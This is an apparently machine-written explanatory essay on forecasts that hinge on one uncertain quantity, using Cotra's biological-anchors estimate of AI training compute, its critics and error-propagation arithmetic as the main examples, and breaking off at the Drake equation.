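# Forecasts dominated by one uncertain quantity, and what to do about them

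## How a forecast comes to rest on one quantity

Threshold forecasts are a common way to predict when something will happen for the first time. The forecaster picks a quantity that is growing, estimates the level it must reach before the event can happen, and calculates when it will get there. This takes three numbers: the required level, the present level and the growth rate. Demographers predicting when a city will pass a million people know the required level, so the only uncertainty in their forecast comes from the growth rate. Other forecasters can measure the present level and the growth rate but can only guess at the required level.

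The best-known case comes from artificial intelligence. Companies train an AI system by having a program attempt a task, such as predicting the next word of a text, and then adjust itself, an enormous number of times. Each round takes arithmetic. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, lists the training run for the model Grok 4 as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations (a 5 followed by 26 zeros), and estimates that the largest runs have grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. If an AI able to do some important job needed 5 × 10³⁰ operations, a number chosen only for illustration, the largest run would have to grow by a factor of 10,000, which would take a little under six years at that rate.

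How much would it matter if one of these numbers were wrong? Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth rate runs from fourfold to sixfold a year. Across that whole interval the waiting time only moves between about 5.1 and 6.6 years. But if the requirement is a thousand times higher than supposed, the wait becomes ten years, and published estimates of the computing power that a very capable AI would need differ by much more than a thousand. So the date depends mostly on the requirement. An input like this, whose estimated value fixes the scale of a forecast, is an anchor quantity. (The term has nothing to do with the psychological bias called anchoring, in which people's judgements drift towards the first number they happen to see.)

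### Counting in orders of magnitude

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so five orders of magnitude is a factor of 100,000. The base-ten logarithm of a number is the power to which ten must be raised to give that number. The logarithm of 10,000 is 4, and the logarithm of 5 is about 0.7.

Threshold forecasters work in logarithms because growth multiplies. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a set of charts updated in November 2026, gives the growth in training runs in three equivalent forms: fivefold a year, a doubling every 5.2 months, or 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. A 10,000-fold gap is four orders of magnitude, and four divided by 0.7 gives the 5.7 years in the example. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post that looks back on the most famous AI forecast of this kind, describes the last step as "a matter of simple division". The division works only on logarithms,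 because dividing 10,000 by 5 does not give a number of years.

Logarithms also turn products into sums. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate that over ten years better algorithms made training more than four orders of magnitude more efficient, while raw computation grew by seven orders of magnitude. The two gains multiply, so their orders of magnitude add up to more than eleven.

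The way estimates are averaged can also make a forecast depend almost entirely on one of them. Suppose one expert puts a requirement at 10³⁰ and another at 10³⁶. The ordinary average is about 5 × 10³⁵, half the second expert's figure, and the first expert's figure has almost no effect on it. On a logarithmic scale the midpoint is 10³³, which is a thousand times the first estimate and a thousandth of the second. When people do not know a quantity to within several orders of magnitude, the logarithmic midpoint is usually closer to what they mean by "in the middle".

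### Raw and effective compute

The unit for this arithmetic is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures a machine's speed. People often confuse the two. A cluster of chips that sustains 10²⁰ FLOP/s for two months performs about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of the Grok 4 run. In this field, "compute" can mean either the amount of computation or its speed.

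Raw FLOP is an incomplete measure of progress because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less compute. To account for this, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If a lab uses 10²⁵ FLOP and its methods are ten times as efficient as those of an earlier year, it has 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute relative to that year.

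A training requirement of 10³⁰ FLOP is meaningful only relative to a particular set of algorithms, because better algorithms could train the same system with fewer operations. Forecasters therefore fix the requirement using the methods of a stated reference year and count all later improvements as growth in the level. If they also lowered the requirement to reflect those improvements, they would count them twice.

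The Epoch AI article's guess is that software gains now cut the compute needed for a given capability about tenfold a year. That adds one order of magnitude a year to the 0.7 from bigger runs, so the illustrative 10,000-fold gap would close in less than two and a half years instead of nearly six.

Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI*, a lay summary of the brain-based forecast written around 2021, does the same calculation in money. It compares the amount AI labs can spend on a training run with the price of training a human-brain-sized model on the hardest tasks people do. That price was then roughly a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. Cheaper computing and better software lower the price, while economic growth and commercial interest raise the budget to a trillion dollars or more. The forecast date is when the budget matches the price.

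### From one date to a spread of dates

A forecaster who is unsure of the inputs should report a range of possible dates rather than one, usually as a probability distribution, which spreads 100% probability over all the possible values. The median has half of the probability on each side. The 10th percentile has 10% of the probability below it and the 90th has 90% below it, so the range between them is an 80% interval.

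Distributions over dates tend to be lopsided. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates when AI will fully automate coding at a leading company. One of the forecasters gave a median of mid-2032, with a 10th percentile only five years earlier, in mid-2027, and a 90th percentile more than 50 years later, in 2085. In such a distribution, a few very late outcomes pull the mean well past the median, which is why forecasters of dates mostly quote medians.

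Variance measures how spread out a distribution is, and equals the average squared distance from the mean. If two inputs affect a result in the same way and one is three times as uncertain as the other, the more uncertain one contributes nine times as much variance, because the distances are squared. An input's variance share, the fraction of the forecast's variance that is due to it, can therefore be close to 100% even when several other inputs are uncertain too.

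All but the simplest models lack a neat formula for turning uncertain inputs into a distribution of dates, so forecasters use Monte Carlo simulation. They write down a distribution for each input, draw one value at random from each, run the model with those values, record the answer, and repeat thousands of times. In the training example, the first draw might pair a requirement of 10³¹ FLOP with growth of 4.5-fold a year, which gives 6.6 years. The second might pair 10³⁵ FLOP with 5.5-fold growth, which gives 11.2 years. After 10,000 draws, the forecaster sorts the answers from earliest to latest. The 5,000th is roughly the median, and the 1,000th is roughly the 10th percentile.

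The method is simple but easy to misuse. An input fixed at a single value adds nothing to the spread of forecast dates, however little anyone knows about it. Drawing the inputs separately treats them as unrelated, but high spending on chips and rapid progress in algorithms may well go together, since both depend on how excited investors are. If they do, separate draws produce too few very early and very late dates.

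### Not knowing the number, and not knowing the model

Parameter uncertainty means not knowing the value of an input to a model, such as the speed of software progress. The same Epoch AI article that gives a guess of tenfold a year also gives an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold, and published estimates for the main phase of training range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold. The speed is uncertain partly because companies often do not disclose how much compute they used. More data would reduce the uncertainty, and meanwhile a Monte Carlo simulation can draw values from the interval.

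Structural uncertainty means not knowing whether the model has the right form. For example, multiplying raw compute by an efficiency gain assumes that the gain is the same for small and large training runs. Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggest otherwise. The paper compared the transformer, the network design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. According to the Epoch AI article, the transformer matched the LSTM's performance with 6.3 times less compute in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

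If that pattern holds, companies that stopped enlarging their training runs would also see their software progress slow. A model with two independent growth rates cannot reproduce this, whatever the rates. It is hard to say whether the pattern holds at the frontier, because the experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and applying the result at 10²³ means extrapolating over five orders of magnitude. A forecaster today therefore can't be sure which form of model is right.

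In practice, climate scientists distinguish uncertainty about a model's settings from uncertainty about how the model should work. *Annex VII* (2021), the glossary of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, describes two kinds of ensemble, or group of parallel simulations. In a perturbed parameter ensemble, researchers run one model many times with different internal settings. In a multi-model ensemble, they compare models built by different groups, so the spread of results also reflects differences in how the models work. Neither kind of ensemble will reveal an error that every model shares. To find such errors, the glossary points to systematic comparison with observations.

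AI forecasters rarely have several independent models to compare, so they tend to adjust for structural error by hand. For example, the AI Futures Project's model gave late 2030, but the forecaster moved the median to mid-2032, mainly because of "unknown model limitations and mistakes" and a possible shortage of training data that the model leaves out. Making such an adjustment is reasonable, but its size is purely a matter of judgement.

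### Three anchor quantities

Epoch AI's 2022 summary of the brain-based forecast defines the compute requirement for transformative AI as the number of FLOP needed, with the methods of a stated year, to train an AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, derived the requirement from the computing power of the human brain. In the approach she trusted most, her median ranged from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP, depending on how much experience a system needs to get one useful training example.

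Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the eventual rise in the Earth's surface temperature after carbon dioxide doubles from its pre-industrial level. The IPCC's best estimate is 3 °C (Somerville 2025, *The Sixth Assessment Report of the IPCC*), and its "very likely" range is 2 to 5 °C. The value is still disputed, and *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years* (Boardman, Clarke and colleagues 2026) lists recent estimates from about 2.2 to 4.5 °C.

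The infection fatality rate of a new disease is the share of all infected people who die of it, including those who never see a doctor. Early in an outbreak, doctors mostly see the severe cases, so nobody knows how many people have been infected. For a given number of infections, doubling this rate doubles the forecast death toll.

In each case the direct measurement is missing when people most want the forecast. Nobody had trained a transformative AI when Cotra made her estimate, the climate is not in equilibrium, and mild infections go uncounted. But Cotra's medians span seven orders of magnitude, while the top of the IPCC range is only two and a half times the bottom. Boardman and colleagues still count the climate's sensitivity among the key uncertainties in long-range climate forecasting, so a wide range can't fully explain why one input dominates a forecast. When does a single input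 dominate, and which remedy fits which kind of ignorance?

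## How brain estimates were turned into a compute requirement

Cotra derived a compute requirement from the human brain in three steps. She started with an estimate of how fast a brain computes, worked out how much experience a machine of about that size would need, and then divided her probability among six ways of interpreting the biological evidence.

### The speed of a brain

Forecasters had used the brain this way before. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how much calculation the retina does, scaled the result up to the whole brain and got about 10¹³ operations per second. He expected both supercomputers of that speed and human-level AI around 2010. In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil put the brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it in 2023. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a long polemic against such forecasts,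 notes that Moravec was nearly right about the hardware. The supercomputer he predicted arrived in 2008, but human-level AI did not.

Moravec and Kurzweil counted only the computation it takes to run a brain, but training takes far more. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives the example of an image-recognition network that performs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture and took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as much.

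Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by background, wrote that report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the grant-making organisation where Cotra also worked. After consulting more than 30 experts, he concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to do everything the brain does, given the right software. His plausible range ran from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and he gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed.

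The range comes mostly from counting signals. A brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons, connected by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ junctions called synapses. Carlsmith found it most plausible that a neuron sends out an electrical pulse, or spike, between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes reach synapses each second. In a shorter companion piece, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), he allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for each spike that reaches a synapse, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. One FLOP covers a simple model of the spike's effect on the next neuron, and the upper figure leaves room for complications. He also allowed 100 to a million FLOP/s per neuron for the processes that determine whether it fires, which gives the same range. He guessed that the brain's slower chemical signals would add little. Not all of the experts he consulted agreed with the range.

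Carlsmith gave less weight to Moravec's approach, which scales up from a part of the brain that a computer can already imitate. Moravec estimated that 10⁹ calculations per second were enough to match the retina, assuming it only detects edges and movement. Neural networks that predict the retina's actual output need perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The factor for scaling from a retina to a brain ranges from a thousand to a million, depending on whether one compares them by weight, synapses, energy use or some other measure. Applied to the retina alone, the method therefore puts the brain anywhere between 10¹² and 10²⁰ operations per second. Carlsmith also set an upper limit using the brain's energy supply and the minimum energy that computation physically requires. He only briefly discussed the amount of communication inside the brain as further evidence.

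Carlsmith estimated an amount of compute that would be enough, which may be far more than the minimum. He compared the exercise to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough to cross the river but not how few would do. Computers of the right speed already existed in 2020. A $10,000 graphics chip performed up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and the Fugaku supercomputer about 4 × 10¹⁷. If Carlsmith was roughly right, running a brain-sized system was no longer the obstacle, and the open question was how much compute it would take to train one.

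### From speed to training cost

Cotra assumed that a transformative model built with 2020 methods would need about 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, ten times Carlsmith's central figure. In a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, she said the factor of ten combined two guesses. A transformative model would not have to do everything a person can, which might lower the requirement by a factor of ten. But engineered systems are usually worse than evolved ones (a camera is bulkier than an eye and resolves less), and she guessed that this would raise the requirement by a couple of orders of magnitude.

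A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. For a language model, Epoch AI takes this to be the time needed to process three or four words, about what a person reads in a second. Running the model a thousand times faster does not change its FLOP per subjective second, because it also processes a thousand times as many words in the same time.

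To get from there to a training run, Cotra used this formula:

training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

F is the FLOP that the model performs per subjective second. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds it takes to get one useful training example. The bracket gives the number of examples, which depends on P, the number of parameters (the values in a network that training adjusts). Cotra estimated K and α from how data needs had grown in existing networks, and used K = 1,700 and α = 0.8 in a worked example. With α = 0.8, a network with ten times the parameters needs only about six times as many examples.

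P is derived from F. Existing networks performed between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter for each input they processed. Cotra estimated from how fast people talk, read and react that a model would match human speed if it processed 0.1 to 10 inputs a second. A model that performs 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second would then have between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. She centred her distribution on 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the brain's synapses.

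The brain estimate therefore enters the formula twice. If the true F is ten times higher, P is ten times higher too, the model needs six times as many examples, and the total compute goes up about sixtyfold. Carlsmith's range of four orders of magnitude for F becomes a range of about seven for the total.

Cotra applied the calculation to a small case, a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person. She assumed a horizon of one hour of play, or 3,600 subjective seconds, and a model between a bee brain and a mouse brain in size, with 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second and 3 × 10⁹ parameters. (Her printed formula has 10¹¹ parameters, but her answer matches the smaller number.) Training would take about 6.5 × 10¹⁰ examples and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $200 million at the price she assumed. She thought this was enough to explain why nobody had done it, since the skill has little commercial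 value.

For the transformative model, with a horizon of one subjective year, the requirement is 10¹⁶ × 3 × 10⁷ × 6.5 × 10¹⁴, or about 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP. Cotra's median for long horizons is 10³⁸. At shorter horizons, this shortcut gives estimates roughly 7 to 20 times higher than the medians of her full distributions, a small difference on this scale.

### The horizon problem

Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty. By her definition, which AI Futures Project quotes in *Beyond The Last Horizon*, H is essentially the average amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to a model has made it better or worse. A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback on every word, but one learning to manage a research programme may wait years to see the results of a good decision. Cotra considered every value from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible.

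Cotra's case for long horizons starts from how slowly machines learn. Professional StarCraft players train for a few years, while DeepMind trained its StarCraft program, AlphaStar, on 400,000 subjective years of play. A model that could transform the economy would probably have to pick up new skills about as efficiently as people do. Cotra doubted that researchers could write such a learning procedure by hand, so she thought they would have to train a model to learn well, which is called meta-learning. Evolution produced good learners by selecting among animals whose generations lasted months or years. By analogy, it might take months or years of subjective time to find out which of two similar models learns better.

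There are several ways to reduce the need for long-horizon training. People can rate a model's behaviour before its long-term effects appear, as adults do when they praise a child for brushing its teeth. Researchers can train a model on short reasoning steps and then string the steps together. And a model with excellent short-range skills may not need much long-range skill. OpenAI's Dota program beat strong human players with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about twenty, because its quick combat made up for its mediocre strategy.

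Cotra built a toy model of training that mixes short and long horizons, in which the average horizon depends heavily on the mix. She ordered skills by horizon, in steps from one subjective second up to a billion, and supposed that some fraction of the training data goes to the shortest, the same fraction of what is left to the next shortest, and so on. The average horizon is 15 subjective minutes if the fraction is 0.8 and 4.4 subjective years, about 150,000 times longer, if it is 0.2. Nobody knew the fraction, and Cotra wrote that different intuitions on this question were an important reason why the people she talked to disagreed about when transformative AI would come.

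Later work has not settled the value of H. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by a researcher at Epoch AI, examines whether a task's horizon predicts the compute needed to learn it, and tentatively concludes that forecasters cannot use the idea in practice. Horizons are hard to measure accurately, and techniques such as curriculum learning, in which a model practises on easier material first, save compute in ways that are hard to account for. The researcher describes the result as weak, but it is a bad sign for a factor that can change the compute requirement by nine orders of magnitude.

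### Six hypotheses and their weights

Cotra divided the range of H into three equal parts on a logarithmic scale and treated each part as a separate hypothesis about the compute requirement. She added three more hypotheses, based on the human genome, a human lifetime and the whole of evolution. For each hypothesis, she estimated the requirement from a biological quantity, such as the brain's speed or the number of bytes in the genome. These quantities are the "biological anchors" of her title. She weighted the six hypotheses and gave a seventh weight to the chance that all of them underestimate the requirement.

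| Hypothesis | What it rests on | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-scale network, H from 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-scale speed, with one parameter per byte of the genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-scale network, H from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
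| Long horizon | Brain-scale network, H from 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution hypothesis predicts | – | 10% |

The evolution figure, 10⁴¹ FLOP, is the product of two rough numbers. The first is the time since animals with neurons appeared, about 600 million years, which Cotra rounded to 10¹⁶ seconds (it is closer to 2 × 10¹⁶). The second is the computation going on at any one time, which she estimated from nematodes, a group of tiny worms. About 10²¹ nematodes are alive at a time, and at 10⁴ FLOP/s each they perform 10²⁵ FLOP/s in total. Seven billion people at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each would perform slightly less, 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s.

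Cotra had reasons to lower her estimate, since natural selection works with very large populations and a noisy measure of fitness, and engineers could improve on both. She kept the centre where it was, partly to make up for computation she might have missed, but gave the distribution a long tail towards smaller values. Ahuja and Schmidt later checked the figure in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*. They converted the energy that the Earth has received from the Sun into FLOP at the efficiency of the human brain or of the whole human body, and got upper bounds of 6 × 10⁴⁰ and 2 × 10⁴⁰, a little below Cotra's number. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because converting energy at the brain's efficiency requires an estimate of the brain's FLOP/s, and Ahuja and Schmidt describe their work as a draft.

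Over a lifetime of a billion seconds, or 32 years, a brain that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepMind had already used a tenth of that on AlphaStar. Cotra multiplied the lifetime figure by a thousand, mainly because machines learn from far more data than people do. OpenAI, for example, had trained its 2020 language model GPT-3 on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading.

Even after that adjustment, much of the lifetime distribution fell on amounts of compute that companies could already afford. AlphaStar's training run cost around $1 million, and Cotra argued that if a transformative model could be trained for about that much, some company would already have done it. She therefore set the probability of any requirement below AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP to zero and left probabilities above 10²⁷ unchanged. Between those values, she applied a discount that shrank steadily with each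 order of magnitude. She then rescaled every distribution so that its probabilities again summed to 100%. The cut removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution, which moved its median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP. It also removed about 10% of the short-horizon distribution and less than 5% of each of the others.

This is a sensible use of the evidence, but Cotra defined the requirement as what researchers could achieve with 2020 methods and two to five more years of work. That could include designs nobody had tried by 2020, and a company's failure to build something by then is weaker evidence about those.

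The genome hypothesis starts from the fact that evolution searched through genomes, which are compact, rather than directly through the much larger space of possible brains. If engineers could do the same, a model with brain-like speed might need only as many parameters as the genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10⁸. Cotra was sceptical because such a network would perform millions of FLOP per parameter, while existing ones perform at most about a hundred. She also noted that if the hypothesis were right, the video-game model would cost less than $3 million to train, so someone should already have produced one.

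She then set the weights, largely by starting with the hypotheses that required the most compute and working down. She gave a 90% chance that the compute in the evolution hypothesis or less would be enough with 2020 methods, and an 80% chance that the compute in the long-horizon hypothesis or less would be. The three hypotheses requiring the least compute got 35% in total, and medium horizons got the largest single weight. She said she could see how someone might put the 80% nearer to a third. The weights are her judgement about the arguments, and there is no data to calculate them from. She told Filan that combining the distributions with these weights gave a requirement spanning about 22 orders of magnitude.

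### Whether biology says anything about AI

Yudkowsky, who has written about human-level AI since the 1990s, thinks this exercise is worthless. He argues that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power it takes to build one at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first, but the other two are unknown. All they can learn from biology is how much computation evolution needed, using methods very unlike an engineer's. He compares this to forecasting from electricity use. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. People see that this comparison is silly because they know how differently brains and chips use energy. Yudkowsky argues that they take the FLOP comparison seriously only because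 they know so little about how brains use computation.

The analogy only partly supports his objection. More training compute predictably produces better AI models, and Epoch AI points out that many successful methods were decades old and became competitive only when researchers could afford more compute. Wattage has no such relationship to intelligence, except in so far as more power allows more computation. Most of Cotra's estimate also does not copy a biological total. The three horizon hypotheses carry 65% of the weight, and they use the brain only to set the rough size of the model. The ratio of FLOP to parameters and the relationship between parameters and data both come from existing networks. His objection applies in full to the lifetime and evolution hypotheses, which together have 15% of the weight.

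Yudkowsky has a better argument about the direction of the error. Knowledge of how to build AI accumulates and researchers look for the most efficient method, so an estimate based on the best method available today will, on average, be too high. He recalls that around 2006 someone on the internet added up evolution's computation, got about 10⁴³ operations and concluded that AI was a long way off. Yudkowsky did not know then which method would beat evolutionary search, but he was sure that something would.

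Cotra assumed that better algorithms halve the compute requirement every two to three years. Yudkowsky objects that steady efficiency gains on an old method are a poor model of switching to a new one. At Cotra's rate, algorithms would have become about fifty times more efficient between 2006 and 2021, so the techniques of 2006 with fifty times the compute should have matched the AI of 2021, which is hard to believe. Yudkowsky is probably right that Cotra's requirement errs on the high side. Cotra's central date now looks about twenty years too late, according to Astral Codex Ten, but assuming growth that is too slow could have caused that just as easily.

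The best defence of Cotra's method, Karnofsky's *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, concedes that nobody is likely to build transformative AI by brute-force training on very long tasks, and that the method leaves out obvious obstacles, such as finding suitable training data. Karnofsky uses the method to set limits on what it is reasonable to believe. On Cotra's projections, someone could afford by 2060 to train models ten times the size of a brain on tasks that take enormous computation to attempt even once, and by 2100 to perform as much computation as all the animals in history. Given that much compute and decades to solve the other problems, he would be surprised if nobody had succeeded. He put the chance of transformative AI at 50% by 2060 and two-thirds by 2100, but could sympathise with anyone between 25% and 75% for the earlier date, and between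 a third and 90% for the later one.

An upper limit on the compute needed requires only that some method would work with that much compute, because the most efficient method then needs no more. This assumes much less about biology, since engineers do not have to copy the brain or replay evolution. Carlsmith uses the same reasoning to get from brain estimates to a compute requirement. Yudkowsky doubted even this limit, because he suspected that a network of GPT-3's type, scaled up to Cotra's brain-like size, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Larger training runs have since taken such models far past GPT-3, but developers also changed the training methods, so this is not a clean test of his claim.

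The limit is only an upper bound, so even if 10³⁸ FLOP would be enough, 10²⁸ might be enough too. Karnofsky therefore has to rely on other considerations for early dates. He gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance by 2036 but resisted going above 50%, partly because fifteen years might be too short to assemble the right data and training environments. He also saw no particular reason to expect a completely new approach in that time. These are judgements about the pace of research, and Cotra's distribution offers little evidence to persuade someone who disagrees with them.

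Cotra also drew a stronger conclusion from the distribution than a limit can support. She took a median date of 2050 from it, which implies that transformative AI is equally likely to arrive before or after then. She did tell Filan that the true date could fall on either side, since researchers might find a method that needs less compute or might lack the data to use the compute. But if Karnofsky's defence is right, the estimate supports only a date by which transformative AI would be unsurprising, and the 50% mark needs a separate justification.

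## How uncertainty in one input passes into the forecast date

Suppose the required level is R orders of magnitude above the present level, and the level grows by g orders of magnitude a year. The waiting time in years is

T = R / g

If the gap R turns out larger by a small amount ΔR, the wait grows by ΔR/g years, where g is the growth per year. If growth turns out faster by a small amount Δg, the wait shrinks by about R × Δg/g² years. Only the second change depends on the size of the gap, because an error in the growth rate accumulates over the whole wait.

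### The variance of the waiting time

Ku (1966), in *Notes on the Use of Propagation of Error Formulas*, a guide for physical scientists from the US National Bureau of Standards, sets out the general rule for turning these effects into a spread of dates. Take each input's standard deviation (σ, the square root of its variance), multiply it by the effect of a one-unit change in that input, square the result, and add up the squares. If the two inputs are unrelated, this gives

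σ_T² ≈ (σ_R / g)² + (R σ_g / g²)²

Dividing both sides by T² puts everything in terms of relative spreads, meaning standard deviations divided by means:

(σ_T / T)² ≈ (σ_R / R)² + (σ_g / g)²

The variance share of R is therefore its squared relative spread divided by the sum of the two squared relative spreads.

Suppose the gap is 12 orders of magnitude with a standard deviation of 4, and effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, or 0.556 orders of magnitude, with a relative spread of 20%. These numbers are simplified, but the gap and growth rate are close to those that Astral Codex Ten attributes to Cotra's forecast. The wait is 12/0.556, or about 21.6 years. Uncertainty about the gap contributes 4/0.556, or 7.2 years of spread, and uncertainty about growth contributes 20% of 21.6, or 4.3 years. The squares of these spreads add, so the combined standard deviation is 8.4 years rather than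 11.5. The squared relative spreads are 0.111 for the gap and 0.04 for growth, so the gap accounts for about 74% of the variance.

That share depends on being fairly sure about growth. A 20% relative spread means that growth probably lies between 2.8-fold and 4.7-fold a year. If the relative spread were a third, or roughly 2.3-fold to 5.5-fold a year, the two inputs would contribute equally. Forecasters have reason to be that unsure. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. It multiplies growth in hardware performance, investment and algorithmic efficiency to get that figure, and warns that their uncertainties compound. Epoch AI's interval for software progress alone, from twofold to fiftyfold a year, implies a relative spread of about a third in the growth of effective compute.

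The gap's share of the variance also rises as the threshold gets closer. If compute grows until only 6 orders of magnitude remain, and nobody has learned more about the requirement, the gap still has a standard deviation of 4 and still contributes 7.2 years. Uncertainty about growth applies to a wait half as long and contributes only 2.2 years, so the gap's share rises to about 92%. In practice people do learn about the requirement along the way, as Cotra did when she ruled out requirements below AlphaStar's training compute.

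### Checking the formula against a simulation

Ku's rule approximates the relationship between inputs and output as a straight line near the average values. Ku judged it adequate when standard deviations are small compared with means, and his numerical checks assumed means at least ten times the standard deviations. In the example, the mean is only three times the standard deviation for the gap and five times for growth.

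The approximation still works fairly well because T is a straight-line function of R, so the gap's distribution, however wide, causes no error by itself. The error comes from dividing by an uncertain g. A decrease in g lengthens the wait by more than an equal increase shortens it. If g is 20% below average, the wait is 27 years, 5.4 years more than the central figure, while if g is 20% above average, the wait is 18 years, 3.6 years less.

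A Monte Carlo simulation that draws both inputs from bell curves would give a lopsided spread of dates. The median would be 21.6 years, the same as the formula gives, and the 10th and 90th percentiles would be about 12 and 34 years. A bell curve with the formula's standard deviation would put those percentiles at 11 and 32 years.

About 13 in every 10,000 simulated draws would have a negative gap, which puts the event in the past. Very rarely, a draw would have growth close to zero and a wait of thousands of years. *The Quotient of Normal Random Variables* (2018) notes that the ratio of two such bell curves has no finite mean or variance, so the simulated average would never settle down completely, however many draws the forecaster made, although the percentiles would. Drawing growth from a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and can't reach zero, removes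 this problem. The standard deviation is then 8.8 years instead of 8.4, and the gap alone accounts for 71% of the variance instead of 74%.

### Fixed inputs have no share

If the forecaster enters growth as exactly 3.6-fold a year, σ_g is zero, the standard deviation of the wait falls from 8.4 to 7.2 years, and the gap's share rises to 100%. The requirement then looks like the only quantity worth studying, although nobody has learned anything new about growth.

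Cotra's model used single values for the rate at which compute gets cheaper and the rate of algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought this made its range of dates too narrow, according to Astral Codex Ten. Whether one input dominates a forecast depends on the spreads the forecaster entered, and formal sensitivity indices have the same limitation.

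### What an extra order of magnitude costs

If the input grows by g orders of magnitude a year, each extra order of magnitude in the requirement delays the forecast date by 1/g years. The delay is 1.8 years at 3.6-fold annual growth, one year at the tenfold growth in *From AGI to ASI*, and almost nine years at 1.3-fold growth.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, calls the sensitivity of brain-based forecasts "extreme" and warns that modest changes in the biological estimates can shift the predicted date by decades. In Cotra's formula, raising the estimate of the brain's speed tenfold raises the compute requirement about sixtyfold, or 1.8 orders of magnitude. If compute grows 3.6-fold a year, that delays the predicted date by a little over three years. Moving the date by two decades would take 11 orders of magnitude,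 which is more than the difference between her short-horizon and evolution hypotheses. The warning is right only if growth slows a lot before compute reaches the threshold. At 1.3-fold growth a year, the same tenfold change would delay the date by about 16 years.

Slower growth does most of its damage at the late end of the distribution. Suppose that in the illustrative forecast growth halves after 15 years, when compute has covered about 8.3 orders of magnitude:

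| Gap (orders of magnitude) | Wait with steady growth | Wait if growth halves after 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14 years | 14 years |
| 12 | 22 years | 28 years |
| 16 | 29 years | 43 years |

The dates for low requirements don't change, because compute reaches them before the slowdown, but the date for the highest requirement moves 14 years later. The gap between the first and last rows therefore doubles from 14 years to 28, although the forecaster is equally uncertain about the requirement in both columns.

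Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, found the same pattern in a forecast that does not use the brain. They projected the time horizon of AI systems, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. Their model makes its growth proportional to the growth of compute, and they used OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In their forecast, this slowdown delays AI that completes one-month tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. At an 80% success rate, a harder and therefore more distant milestone, the delay is seven years.

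These delays depend on the assumption that computing power is the bottleneck in finding better algorithms. The assumption rules out a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI research without more hardware. If such a loop occurred, a slowdown in compute would matter less.

### Multiplying many factors

The requirement is usually a product of several uncertain quantities. If they are independent, their variances add on a logarithmic scale. If there are two factors, with standard deviations of 3 orders of magnitude and 1 order of magnitude, learning the second exactly would reduce the overall standard deviation only from 3.2 orders of magnitude to 3.

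Many modest uncertainties add up, but the total grows more slowly than the number of factors. If seven independent factors each have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, their product has a standard deviation of about 2.6 orders of magnitude. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) points out that multiplying seven rough estimates therefore does not give an order-of-magnitude estimate.

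The seven estimates come from the Drake equation, which is used to guess how many detectable civilisations there are in the Milky Way:

N = R* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

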